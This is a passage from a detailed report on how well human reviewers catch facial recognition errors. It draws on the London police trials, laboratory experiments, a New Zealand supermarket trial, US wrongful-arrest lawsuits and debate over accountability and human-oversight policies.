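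Operators rejected 16 of the 42 alerts and judged 26 credible. Four of those 26 people disappeared into the crowd. Officers stopped the other 22, and identity checks showed that 14 were the wrong person and 8 the right one. The 19% that critics often quote is these 8 correct matches as a share of all 42 alerts. Review nearly doubled the share of correct matches, to 36% of the people stopped, but most of those stopped were still the wrong person.

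If all 16 rejected alerts were wrong, the operators caught 16 of 30 known or presumed false alerts, or 53%. The true figure could be lower, because nobody checked the identities of the people they let go. In one other case, an officer in the street followed up a match that the control room had rejected, and it proved correct.

The operators seem to have become more sceptical over time. In the first two deployments, they accepted every alert they could act on, and all five people stopped as a result had been wrongly matched. They first rejected an alert about halfway through the third deployment, and they rejected far more from then until the end of the trial. On the same assumption, they caught 16 of 25 false alerts across the last four deployments. But the watchlists, locations and other conditions also changed. Some of the later rejections were also easy, because the software had matched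 people of different sexes or ethnicities.

Early on, the police had reasons to trust the software too much. Officers' briefings stressed that people must check every match, but at one briefing an officer also said the system was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system". Fussey and Murray noticed less of this overconfidence towards the end.

They also observed what they called a "presumption to intervene". Operators sometimes radioed a description to officers in the street while still deciding whether the match was right. Every time they did, officers tried to stop the person, even if the operators went on to reject the match. By the final deployment, the practice was to intervene when operators disagreed. In signal detection terms, this is a low criterion. It is understandable in somebody afraid of losing a dangerous suspect, but the passer-by bears the consequences of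 a mistake.

At the same deployment, officers in the street had handheld devices that received the alerts directly. At least five times, one of these officers decided to stop someone, usually while the control room was still deliberating. In two of those five cases, they stopped the right person. The police had intended the devices to provide a second check on the operators' decisions, but the devices could not do so when an officer acted before the operators had decided.

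The recorded scores suggest that a stricter threshold than the 0.55 the police used would have prevented more wrongful stops than the operators did. Fussey and Murray list the scores for the last four deployments, in which officers stopped nine wrong people and eight right ones. None of the nine scored above 0.60. At 0.64, the force's present threshold, the software would have picked out only three people, all correctly, and missed the other five correct matches. The supplier may have changed the software since, so 0.64 may not be exactly as strict today.

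Pete Fussey later studied the London and South Wales trials with two other sociologists, Davies and Innes. In *‘Assisted’ Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, they argue that officers' discretion shapes how the technology works, but that the technology also shapes their discretion. Computer Weekly explains that an officer who recognises somebody may have grounds to stop them, but with live facial recognition the system recognises the person first. The officer meets a stranger who is already a suspect. This fits the experiments with labels, although those measured judgements about photographs, while the sociologists also considered how officers behave towards people.

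More recent figures are sparse. The Metropolitan Police had ten false alerts in the year to September 2025, four of which led to no stop. If operators rejected all four, they caught 40% of the false alerts. With so few cases, the underlying share could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. It may well be lower than the 79% from the laboratory, which would make sense if a strict threshold leaves mainly close lookalikes.

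### What review does to 27 true and 6 false alerts

In the invented example with 60,000 faces, the software produced 27 true alerts and about 6 false ones. If reviewers accept 67% of the true alerts and 21% of the false ones, the rates at the strictest level of the laboratory test, about 18 true and 1.3 false alerts remain. The share of alerts that are correct rises from 82% to about 93%, but reviewers also reject about 9 correct alerts for wanted people.

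The next table compares this with two other assumptions. The first is that the criterion falls by 0.11, the amount the "same" label moved it in Howard and colleagues' experiment. The second is that reviewers accept every true alert and 60% of false ones, roughly as London's recent figures might suggest.

| Assumption about reviewers | True alerts accepted | False alerts accepted | Accepted alerts that are right | Wanted people rejected |
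|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 27 | 6 | 82% | 0 |
| Laboratory rates (67% and 21%) | 18 | 1.3 | 93% | 9 |
| Laboratory rates with a "same" label (71% and 25%) | 19 | 1.5 | 93% | 8 |
| Recent London rates (100% and 60%) | 27 | 3.6 | 88% | 0 |

Review makes a bigger difference when the crowd contains fewer wanted people. With 3 wanted people, reviewers who perform at the laboratory rates raise the share of correct alerts from 31% to 59%. They wrongly dismiss about one wanted person and prevent nearly five wrongful stops. With 30 wanted people, they wrongly dismiss about two for every wrongful stop they prevent.

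The estimate of 9 wanted people missed is probably too high, because Edakoth and colleagues deliberately chose true pairs with low scores, and many real matches are much clearer. If operators on Kensington Park Road had rejected a third of true alerts, they would have dismissed the alerts for about 14 of the 43 people flagged, but police recorded no alert there as false.

The estimate for false alerts is more likely to be too optimistic. In the invented example, the software wrongly matches only about one in 185 million pairs of strangers. The strictest threshold tested in the laboratory was one in a million, because a collection of about 2,000 people contains too few close lookalikes to test a stricter one. If reviewers make more errors as thresholds become stricter, even beyond that level, they would accept more than 21% of the wrong matches in the example. However, some false alerts in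 the street come from blurred images of people who look nothing alike when an officer sees them clearly.

The officer who approaches the person may see a scar or a difference in height that the camera missed. But this second check is not fully independent, because the officer is comparing the same two similar-looking people and knows that the software and a colleague have already decided they match. The Sydney passport officers also had a live person in front of them, and no software result to influence them, yet they accepted one in seven photographs of someone else.

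False matches are now much rarer in London than they were in the laboratory. Nine of the 12 pairs that Edakoth and colleagues showed volunteers were of different people, which may have made the volunteers readier to answer "different". An operator in London may work through many deployments without seeing a false alert. White and colleagues, in their study of candidate lists, cite laboratory work in which people checking identity photographs became worse at noticing mismatches when only 10% of the pairs were mismatched. Because false alerts are rare, operators are also hard to assess. With ten false alerts a year, London's police would need nearly ten years of records to measure, to within 10 percentage points, the share that their operators catch.

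## What makes human review more effective

An operator in a police van who checks a facial recognition match needs clear pictures, a few seconds to look, and enough skill with faces to notice if the software has flagged the wrong woman. To prevent the stop, the operator also needs the power to call off the officers in the street, and confidence of not being punished if the woman turns out to be wanted after all.

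Psychologists have tested several ways to improve reviewers' skill and the information they have. They have studied authority and blame much less, although problems with these may be easier to fix. In London's early trials, officers in the street sometimes stopped people while the control room was still deliberating. A force could prevent this by barring officers from approaching a flagged person until the operator has accepted the match.

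### Choosing people who are good with faces

Some people are far better than others at comparing strangers' faces, so an employer could test job candidates and hire the best. In *Improving face identification with specialist teams* (2018), Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues measured how much this would help. They gave 114 students several face tests and, a week later, a simulation of Australian passport officers' work. For each of 80 passport applications, the students compared the applicant's photograph with four faces that facial recognition software had picked out. In half of the applications, one of the four was the applicant's previous passport photograph, which was almost ten years old on average.

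| Students | Reported a match when the applicant was in the list | Reported a match when the applicant was not |
|---|---|---|
| All 114 | 74.5% | 20.8% |
| Those well above average on the earlier tests | 78.1% | 13.1% |
| The ten best on the earlier tests | 78.1% | 11.3% |

Balsdon and colleagues found that choosing students who were at least one standard deviation above average raised overall accuracy by only about 7 percentage points, a gain they called surprisingly modest. Some of those chosen still did worse than the average student. But false alarms fell by more than a third, which matters a great deal if each one could make an innocent person a suspect.

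The best predictor of a student's score was their score on the same task a week earlier, with different faces. The correlation was 0.60, against 0.46 for a standard face-matching test and 0.41 for a face-memory test. A police force should therefore test applicants on images like those from its own cameras. Asking applicants how confident they feel is not enough, because Carragher and colleagues found almost no relationship between people's confidence in their face matching and their accuracy.

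Professional specialist teams have outscored students by 10 to 20 points, a larger gain than selection achieved in this experiment. Balsdon and colleagues suggest that motivation, training and experience may explain the rest of the gap. The evidence on training is mixed. Carragher and colleagues describe face matching as rather resistant to training, but Edakoth and colleagues cite research in which beginners improved when told to compare particular facial features.

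Employers can also choose between super-recognisers, who have an unusual natural talent for faces, and facial examiners, who have long training. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports similarly high accuracy for both, but super-recognisers decided quickly and confidently and leaned towards answering "same person", while examiners were slower and had no such leaning. *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) also reports that examiners agreed with one another more than super-recognisers did.

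Examiners seem the better choice for retrospective searches, where they have time to work. A super-recogniser's speed is useful for live alerts, but their tendency to judge that two faces belong to the same person is a drawback when the software has already reported a match.

### Combining separate judgements

Balsdon and colleagues got a larger improvement by averaging the ratings of people who had worked alone. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect result scores 1, the average student scored 0.873 and teams of three averaged 0.941. Teams of three chosen from the best students reached 0.963. Increasing the team size beyond eight brought little further benefit.

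Averaging works partly because people make different random mistakes. It also balances someone who answers "same" too readily against someone who is too reluctant.

A person's rating can be combined with the software's score in the same way. If the two have sensitivities d₁ and d₂ and their errors have a correlation of r, signal detection theory gives the sensitivity of the best possible combination as

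d = √[(d₁² + d₂² − 2 × r × d₁ × d₂) / (1 − r²)]

Suppose that, on a set of difficult pairs, a human reviewer has a sensitivity of 1.4 and the software has a sensitivity of 2.0. If half the pairs show the same person, the reviewer alone would be right 76% of the time and the software alone 84%. Combining their judgments would raise accuracy to 89% if their errors were unrelated, but only to 85% if their errors had a correlation of 0.5, which is hardly better than the software alone.

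People and software find some of the same faces confusing. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) found a correlation of about 0.5 between volunteers' average ratings and a system's scores for pairs showing the same person, in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*. The correlation should be lower for a single reviewer, whose ratings contain more random error. Hua and colleagues cite earlier studies in which statistically combining independent human and machine decisions did significantly better than either alone.

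A reviewer's judgement stops being independent once they see the software's answer. Asking them to decide first does not solve this if they can then change their mind. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, people compared pairs of faces, then saw the system's answer and could change their own. On the pairs that the system got wrong, their accuracy fell by 31% of its original level when they had seen the faces for ten seconds, and by about 45% when they had seen them for two or five. They might have resisted the system's errors better if they could have looked at the faces again.

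A better procedure would lock the reviewer's first rating and use a formula to combine it with the software's score. For example, a hesitant "same" and a score barely above the threshold might together be too weak to justify a stop. Nobody seems to have tested this with police reviewing live alerts. It has an obvious weakness there, because the operator knows that the software has already matched every pair on the screen, unless the force mixes in some pairs that the software rejected.

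### Requiring two people to agree

From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to verify an identification separately before anyone acts on it. The rule covers high-risk systems that identify people from a distance, but EU or national lawmakers who consider it disproportionate can exempt police, immigration, border and asylum authorities. A supermarket could therefore have to use two reviewers while the police used one.

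Requiring a second reviewer to accept each match prevents some wrongful stops but also rejects more correct matches. Suppose two reviewers each accept 21% of false matches and 67% of true ones, the rates at the strictest level of Edakoth and colleagues' test. If they judged independently and both had to accept a match, they would accept about 4% of the false matches (0.21 × 0.21) but only about 45% of the true ones (0.67 × 0.67). The table applies this rule and others to the invented example of 27 true and 6 false alerts.

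| Rule for accepting an alert | True alerts accepted | False alerts accepted | Accepted alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer says yes | 18 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Both of two reviewers say yes | 12 | 0.3 | 98% |
| At least one of two says yes | 24 | 2.3 | 91% |
| At least two of three say yes | 20 | 0.7 | 97% |

Requiring two reviewers to agree prevents one more wrongful stop than using a single reviewer, but misses six more wanted people. A majority vote of three reviewers results in fewer wrongful stops and fewer missed wanted people than a single reviewer. Three people could rarely confer before a passer-by disappeared, but they could easily vote on a candidate list from a retrospective search.

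These figures are based on the assumption that reviewers make unrelated mistakes. But Mueller and colleagues found that the same pairs tended to confuse different groups of volunteers. They split their volunteers into random halves and compared the average ratings each half gave to 16 pairs of different people. The correlations between the halves were between 0.83 and 0.92.

Suppose a fifth of false matches are lookalikes that fool any reviewer 80% of the time, and the rest fool a reviewer about 6% of the time. One reviewer would still accept 21% of all false matches. Two reviewers would both accept about 13%, three times the 4% we get by multiplying 21% by 21%. The second reviewer would catch nearly all of the first one's careless mistakes but few of the lookalikes.

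The second reviewer should also not know what the first one decided, because a colleague's answer can sway people as much as the software's. For example, a sergeant who says "I think it's him, do you agree?" is not getting an independent opinion.

### When nearly every alert is right

Reviewers are more likely to miss a wrong match when wrong matches are rare. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed about 25% of mismatched pairs when half of all pairs were mismatched, but nearly 50% when only a tenth were.

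Mueller and colleagues used 160 pairs of faces, of which only 16 showed different people. The volunteers, all Londoners, rated each pair before and after seeing the output of a real facial recognition system. The researchers told them that the system had been over 99.9% accurate in earlier tests. It judged all 160 pairs correctly. One group of 54 saw the system's similarity scores, and another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch".

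People improved by similar amounts with the system's help whether or not they saw its scores, but nobody matched its perfect accuracy. The group without scores was more inclined to answer "same", so it missed more of the mismatches. The system's answer also raised that group's confidence as much on borderline pairs as on clear ones, whereas people who saw scores changed their ratings less when the score was near the threshold.

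A third group of 111 people judged the pairs without any software and leaned towards "same" about as much as the group that saw plain answers. The scores therefore seem to have reduced a bias caused by the rarity of mismatches.

This is a good reason to show reviewers the score with the threshold beside it. But the system in this experiment made no mistakes, so the results can't show whether scores help people catch a false alert. An operator might also mistake the score for a probability. Mueller and colleagues avoided some confusion by rescaling the scores so that the threshold was always 0.5 and explaining the scale at the start.

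Answering "same" more often when most alerts are right can be rational, depending on how bad the reviewer considers each kind of mistake. Suppose a reviewer thinks that a wrongful stop is k times as bad as letting a wanted person go. If there are T true alerts and F false ones, the criterion that does the least total harm is

c = ln(k × F/T) / d′

A reviewer who considered a wrongful stop and a missed suspect equally bad should accept 97% of true alerts and 72% of false ones, given 27 true alerts, 6 false ones and a sensitivity of 1.24. To be as cautious as Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers, the reviewer would have to consider a wrongful stop nearly six times as bad as a missed suspect.

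Penalties can undermine review even if the reviewer is skilled and honest. An operator who expects a reprimand for letting a robber go, but hears nothing when officers stop the wrong person, has a reason to accept almost every match. Police chiefs can counter this by stating how much doubt should prevent a stop, and by investigating wrongful stops as seriously as missed suspects. They could also tell officers not to intervene when operators disagree, reversing the practice in London's early trials. The only drawback would be some missed matches.

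Giving reviewers more time is a weaker remedy. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, people who had the system's help were right 77.6% of the time after seeing the faces for two seconds and 79.8% after ten. But the extra time also made them less likely to change their answers to match the system's, so it may still be worth giving when reviewers don't have to decide before a suspect leaves.

### Choosing software whose mistakes people can see

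Edakoth and colleagues recommend that buyers consider both how many errors an algorithm makes and how well reviewers can catch them. Their reviewers found some algorithms' false positives much easier to catch than others'.

Suppose one system produces 10 false alerts a year, of which reviewers accept 29%, and another produces 15, of which they accept 17%. Those acceptance rates are roughly the highest and lowest at the strictest level of the test. After review, the first system would lead to 2.9 wrong matches a year and the second to about 2.6, so a buyer who compared only the software's error rates would choose the slightly more harmful system.

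It's too early to choose a supplier on this basis, because the test used so few false positives from each algorithm and current testing standards do not measure how well software and reviewers perform together. A regulator could measure this by collecting a few hundred false positives from each competing algorithm, mixing them with true matches, and showing them to the same reviewers.

Obvious errors may also help less in practice than this arithmetic implies, because reviewers defer to the software. Mueller and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a simulated system erred either on pairs that people found easy or on pairs they found hard. People using the system did no better when its errors were on easy pairs. A system that confuses a man with a woman might also lead its users to distrust its correct answers. Still, a buyer choosing between two equally accurate systems risks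 little by preferring the one with more obvious errors.

### Two staff checks in New Zealand supermarkets

The supermarket company Foodstuffs North Island tried live facial recognition in 25 of its shops between February and September 2024. The system compared faces with each shop's own watchlist, to which staff had added people mainly for violent or threatening behaviour. Two trained staff were supposed to verify each match. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced*, the system made about 226 million scans, including repeated scans of the same people. It produced 1,742 alerts, of which 1,208 were confirmed matches.

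Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* (2024) reports that staff approached the wrong person nine times and asked two of those people to leave. The evaluators, hired by the company, attributed all nine cases to failures in the human process.

The company said it had "gotten it right over 98% of the time". That could be true of the staff's checks, but not of the alerts themselves, because only 69% were confirmed as correct matches. If all 534 unconfirmed alerts were false and staff wrongly accepted only nine of them, they caught about 98% of the false alerts, far more than volunteers do in laboratories. However, staff approached somebody after only about half of the alerts, so they may never have discovered some of their mistakes.

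The records were also poor. In *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, Sagen quotes the inquiry's estimate that in up to 13 cases, staff approached somebody without the two checks or later found they had the wrong person. In another 104 cases, the notes left unclear whether the match was right, whether staff had approached the person, or both. Sagen, who opposes the technology, adds the two figures to get 117 potential failures.

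That total is an upper limit, since an incomplete note does not prove a mistake. But in 31 of the 104 cases, staff had definitely approached somebody and had not recorded whether the person was a match. If all 31 people were wrongly matched, the number of wrongful approaches would rise from 9 to 40.

Staff had also put poor photographs on the watchlists. The inquiry found that the company should have checked for these before the trial, and that its failure to do so contributed to a serious misidentification. A second reviewer helps little if both reviewers must compare a shopper with the same poor photograph.

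The privacy commissioner concluded that the trial complied with New Zealand's Privacy Act. The intrusion was high because the cameras scanned every customer, but the safeguards reduced it to an acceptable level. These safeguards included deleting unmatched images immediately, keeping each shop's watchlist separate and raising the alert threshold from 90% to 92.5% during the trial.

The commissioner was less sure about bias, because the supplier had not trained the software on New Zealand's population. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) therefore treats human checks as necessary to reduce the remaining risk to Māori and Pacific people. The trial gives little evidence that the checks reduce it. Sagen complains that the records don't break down misidentifications by ethnicity or gender, and the commissioner has told the company to monitor the effect of skin tone in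 future.

Foodstuffs gave its staff more training and changed its checks. According to Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026), the threshold is now 93%, and two people must approve each new watchlist entry and check that the photograph is good enough. The system records the names of the staff who verify a match. It sends details of each alert to head office, which keeps them for three years for auditing.

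Those details do not include the shopper's face, which the system deletes at midnight. This protects shoppers. An auditor who arrives the next day can still find out who approved a match, but can't check whether the two faces looked alike unless the shop's separate CCTV still has the footage. The company could let auditors examine a sample each evening, or keep a small random sample for a few weeks where shop staff can't reach it.

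### Auditing the reviewers

The most direct way to test reviewers is to show them, without warning, matches that the auditor knows are false. Airports similarly add images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. An auditor could use photographs of volunteers whom the software has confused with each other, since randomly chosen strangers would be too easy to tell apart. The system would have to cancel each planted alert as soon as the operator answered, before an officer approached anyone.

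London's police have too few false alerts to assess their operators, and planting known false matches would solve this problem. If an operator catches 80% of false matches in the long run, a test with 60 planted ones would usually give a result between 70% and 90%. Unlike the Sydney passport officers, the operator could also learn straight away whether each decision was right, which might help them improve.

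Planted matches may do less to keep operators alert. On a day with 43 real alerts, as on Kensington Park Road, five planted alerts would make up about a tenth of the total. When mismatches were that rare in Papesh and Goldinger's experiment, people missed nearly half of them. Planting enough to make up half of all alerts would double the operators' work and distract them from real suspects.

Auditors can also look at how often each reviewer rejects the software's matches. A reviewer who has accepted 500 alerts in a row deserves a closer look. But the rejection rate is easy to misread, because it depends on how many alerts are false. With 27 true alerts and 6 false ones, a perfect reviewer would reject 18%. A reviewer who rejected six alerts at random would have the same rate but catch only about one of the false ones. The rate is more useful for comparing reviewers on the same deployments,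 or for noticing a sudden change after a software update.

Reviewers should also record why they accepted or rejected a match, before they learn whether they were right. An auditor can check "scar on the left cheek in both pictures" but not "looks like him." For a live alert, the operator could choose a reason from a short list on the screen and add details later. A written reason doesn't prove that the reviewer relied on it, but having to name a feature may encourage them to look for one.

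Auditors should examine some rejected alerts too, or reviewers could look careful by rejecting everything. A police force could keep a small sample of rejected alerts for a few days and have facial examiners judge whether the faces match without seeing the operator's decision. The examiners would sometimes be wrong, and the force would have to keep pictures of people it had decided not to stop, so the sample should be no larger than necessary.

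Finally, the log should record what happened after each rejection. If supervisors often overrule one operator, the auditor should find out who was right. The auditor should also check whether the operators who reject the most matches are more likely to lose the job, and compare their scores on the planted matches with those of their replacements.

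## Who is accountable when a wrong match is acted on

People are accountable for a decision if they must explain it to someone who can impose consequences, such as a judge who can award damages or a police chief who can discipline an officer. An audit log may record which operator accepted a false match, but this changes little unless someone with that power asks the operator to explain the decision.

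Involving a person in the process does not by itself make anyone accountable. A reviewer who accepts every match is not accountable if no one ever questions those decisions. And a police force could be accountable for a system that nobody supervised if a court could order the force to pay damages for the system's mistakes.

American lawsuits give the most detailed accounts of what happens when police act on a wrong match. In one of them, the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) reports 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States after false matches. The lawsuits can show how human checks fail, but not how often, because nobody publishes a count of the false matches that detectives noticed and dropped.

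### Osorio v. Kilmer

Police arrested and jailed Alain Vizcay Osorio after facial recognition software linked him to an attempt to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after he showed he was not at the bank when somebody presented the cheque. He is suing Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, for false arrest and malicious prosecution, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

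Osorio says in his complaint that the Florence police had a lead-only rule, under which a match may suggest whom to investigate but cannot establish who committed the crime. He alleges that Kilmer relied on the match alone and did not properly verify his identity. Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

In November 2026 a federal judge, Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss the case. He ruled that the US Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Kilmer had argued that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law, which is the test for qualified immunity. This immunity protects American officials from paying damages unless they should have known they were breaking the law. Meredith decided that Kilmer did not have this protection at this stage.

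When a defendant asks for a dismissal, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and considers whether they would amount to a violation. The ruling therefore establishes that Osorio has a valid claim if his account is right, but leaves open whether Kilmer had other evidence, what he told the judge who issued the arrest warrant, and how much Osorio should receive. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling, though lawyers in similar cases will cite it.

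Two human checks, the detective's investigation and the decision to issue a warrant, should have protected Osorio. If his account is right, the warrant decision failed because the investigation did, since a judge who hears only from the police can't correct for what they leave out. Meredith saw "good reason" to believe that Kilmer would not have obtained the warrant if he had "painted a full picture" of how he identified Osorio.

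Osorio's claim rests on the Constitution, and a police department's own rules may give him little help. The Kentucky League of Cities (2025), an association of city governments, publishes a model facial recognition policy under which a proven violation "can only form the basis for internal discipline and/or criminal charges". The policy therefore offers no remedy to a person who was jailed because an officer broke it.

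### A lead-only rule with no next step

Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, also had a lead-only rule. Their written order describes results from the state's main facial recognition database as "strictly investigative leads". Robert Dillon is suing the city, two officers and the Jacksonville sheriff in a case involving facial recognition, and the account that follows is his side. The police department and the sheriff's office told ABC News that they could not comment (*Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology*, 2026).

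In November 2023 a man in a McDonald's tried to persuade a girl under twelve to leave with him. The manager told police that the man was a regular customer. An officer used a phone to photograph the security footage on a computer screen, and a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran those photos, or others of no better quality, through facial recognition software. The sergeant reported that Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away, was a "93% match on facial features."

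The investigating officer phoned Dillon, who said he had never visited Jacksonville Beach and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. A few weeks later, one of the officer's colleagues showed the manager six photographs, and she was "100%" sure that Dillon's was the right one. She had been busy that night and had not followed what the man said to the girl. Police also searched licence plate reader records, which showed neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident or the days on either side. This was weak evidence on its own, since he could have come in another car, but together with the distance and the scar it should have made someone doubt the match.

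After six months without further investigation, the officer applied for a warrant. He cited the 93% match and the manager's choice, but left out the phone call, the licence plate search, the 300 miles and the manager's remark about a regular customer. A judge signed the warrant the next day. Dillon spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to get out. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

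At least four people could have prevented the arrest: the sergeant, the investigating officer, the prosecutor who received the warrant request and the judge. If Dillon is right, the sergeant sent a similarity score without explaining that it was not a probability, and the officer disregarded almost all the evidence he had that pointed away from Dillon. The prosecutor and judge may have had no way of knowing this.

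The order was also at fault. It required officers to decide identity for themselves, but it set no standard for image quality, did not specify what evidence would confirm a match, and did not require a supervisor to review the warrant application. The investigating officer could have believed he was complying because he had arranged a photo lineup.

### Why a photo lineup adds little

A lineup normally tests a suspicion that police formed on grounds other than appearance. If they suspect an innocent man because his car was near the scene, he probably doesn't look much like the culprit, so a witness has no particular reason to pick him. But facial recognition software selects people because they look like the culprit. If police then place the selected man's photograph among those of people who resemble him, he is likely to be the closest match to the witness's memory, whether or not he is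 guilty.

Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 30% chance that the software's candidate is the culprit, and that witnesses pick the culprit 60% of the time when his picture is in the lineup. They pick an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time but a close lookalike 40% of the time. The effect of the lineup follows from

odds of guilt after = odds of guilt before × (share of culprits picked / share of innocent suspects picked)

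Being picked from a lineup would raise the probability of guilt from 30% to 72% for an ordinary suspect, but only to 39% for the software's candidate. A detective who treats the lineup as independent confirmation will be far too confident, as will a judge who reads about it in a warrant application. According to the ACLU, witnesses picked the software's lookalike from a lineup in more than half of the 15 known cases.

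Detroit police arrested people after false matches at least three times between 2019 and 2023. In January 2020 they arrested Robert Williams at home in front of his family and held him overnight. Jones (2026) describes in *The Face of Criminality* how officers then showed him images from a shop's security camera, and he told them, "No, this is not me." The human check was a photo lineup, which repeated the software's error. Three years later police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking, again after a false match and a lineup.

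Detroit and Indiana now prohibit arrests based only on a match followed by a lineup. This is much better than telling officers to treat a match as a lead, because a supervisor can easily see whether a warrant application contains other evidence. But the ACLU says police in New Jersey and Maryland made wrongful arrests after an officer, rather than a witness in a lineup, looked at the pictures and confirmed the match. A rule that mentions only lineups might not cover these cases. It would be safer to require some evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect's appearance, such as a phone's location, a payment or a fingerprint.

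Courts have not clearly endorsed such a requirement. According to the ACLU's *Woodruff v. Oliver*, the group argued that the match had tainted the whole investigation and that police had lacked grounds to arrest Woodruff. The judge dismissed her suit, according to Ed White's Associated Press report, *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police*. The two outcomes are compatible, because Osorio says police had only a match, whereas in Woodruff's case they also had a witness. But if a lineup is enough to change the outcome, police can avoid the problem in Osorio's case by holding one, without learning anything more about whether they have the right person.

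### Fargo, where there was allegedly no policy

In July 2025 US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was looking after four young children. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, wanted her for bank fraud. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She was freed on Christmas Eve, after her lawyer produced bank records showing she was more than 1,200 miles away at the time of the thefts. By then she had lost her home, her car and her dog, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

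Lipps is suing the city and a detective for $10 million. She alleges that the detective pressed charges despite knowing that she lived in Tennessee and did not fit the description of the woman on camera. She also alleges that he did not disclose that the software had matched her to the photograph on the thief's fake identity card, not to the security footage. This omission would be serious because a fake card may carry a stranger's photograph. Even a correct match would then lead police to the wrong woman, and a reviewer comparing the two pictures would have no reason to object.

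A human check apparently worked in neighbouring West Fargo, where police considered the result insufficient to support charges, according to the lawsuit. The Fargo detective, who allegedly had no policy, training or supervision on facial recognition, acted on it anyway. Officers can reach different conclusions about the same match, so it is hard to blame the software alone.

### Ben Green's argument against relying on human oversight

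Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals. By human oversight Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, meant a person's judgement of a single result, such as a match, and not a council's decision to buy the system. Of the 41 documents, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 emphasise human discretion and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement, which none of them defines. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

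1. People cannot reliably perform the oversight that these policies assign to them.
2. The policies therefore make flawed tools seem safe, and shift blame from the leaders who chose a tool to the staff who operate it.
3. Agencies should therefore have to justify both the tool and the human oversight in public, with evidence, and obtain democratic approval before they adopt the tool.

For the first premise, Green cites research showing that people defer to automated advice even after training. When they overrule an algorithm, they often make things worse. American judges, for example, frequently overrode software that recommended releasing defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explaining how an algorithm reached its answer doesn't reliably help, and can make people trust wrong answers more. Green also thinks it is nearly contradictory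 to ask people to check a system that an agency bought because it outperforms them.

Face matches are easier to check than most algorithmic outputs because the reviewer can see both faces, whereas a judge can't look up whether a defendant will reoffend. Untrained volunteers caught about four in five false positives, even among close lookalikes, and operators in London's early trials probably caught about half. Green fairly cites the London trials as evidence that police thought matches were right three times as often as they were, but also acknowledges that child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. A checker who is worse than the software can still be useful if the two make different mistakes.

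The first premise is therefore true if "reliably" means well enough to justify an arrest, but false if it means that reviewers contribute nothing.

The lawsuits suggest a different weakness. Officers could probably have cleared Lipps or Dillon without being good at comparing faces, by requesting bank records or asking why a regular customer would live 300 miles away. If the allegations are true, the officers were able to find the error but didn't try hard enough or ignored what they found. This is partly encouraging, because accountability can change how hard people try even if it can't make them better at comparing faces.

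Green's main example for the second premise is Detroit. After Williams's arrest, representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed the police for misusing it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work and said that facial recognition had not failed. Yet the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) in Williams's case quotes the chief as having said that the technology used by itself would misidentify people 96% of the time.

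That figure was an estimate, not a measurement, and it is hard to interpret because 24 of the 25 people on a candidate list, or 96%, are wrong matches even when the culprit is on it. But a chief who believes that the software alone is nearly always wrong is relying on detectives to catch nearly all its errors. The chief is then accountable for whether detectives can catch them, as well as for disciplining a detective who didn't.

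Fargo is a partial counterexample, because if its police really had no policy, they used the software without a human oversight rule to reassure them. In Kentucky, Osorio can use the lead-only rule to argue that the detective should have known better, so such a rule can also make someone more accountable.

However, American law supports Green on the position of agencies. A city is liable for an officer's violation of the Constitution only if the victim shows that the city's own policy, custom or failure to train officers caused it. A city with a lead-only order can argue that the officer disobeyed it, even if the order was too vague to be much use. Dillon's lawyers are trying to overcome this defence by arguing that the arrest was a predictable result of poor training and guidance.

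Green's proposal makes sense even if the first premise is only partly true. It would require an agency to show that its reviewers catch errors instead of assuming that they do. Jacksonville Beach would have had to explain publicly how its officers confirm a match, and would have discovered that its order gave no method for doing so. Before adopting the software, the department could have collected some evidence by testing its officers on false matches.

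Public approval can also fail, as when New Orleans police used live alerts that the city council had not permitted. Green also thinks that no form of human oversight could justify Detroit's use of facial recognition, and favours banning police use. That view depends on objections to surveillance and racial bias as well as on the limits of human reviewers, so someone could accept the approval procedure without supporting the ban.

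### Dividing responsibility

Each person or organisation should answer for what it controlled and could reasonably have known.

| Role | What they control | What they should have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The algorithm, how it displays scores, and claims made to buyers | How often it errs on images like those the police use, and why a score looks like a percentage |
| Agency | The purchase, threshold, training and rules | How it knows that its human checks work |
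| Authoriser | Whether to run a search or deployment | Why it was necessary, and why the image was good enough |
| Match reviewer | Whether to pass on a match | Which features agreed or differed, and what warning went with the result |
| Investigating officer | Further enquiries and the warrant application | What other evidence pointed towards the suspect, and what pointed away |

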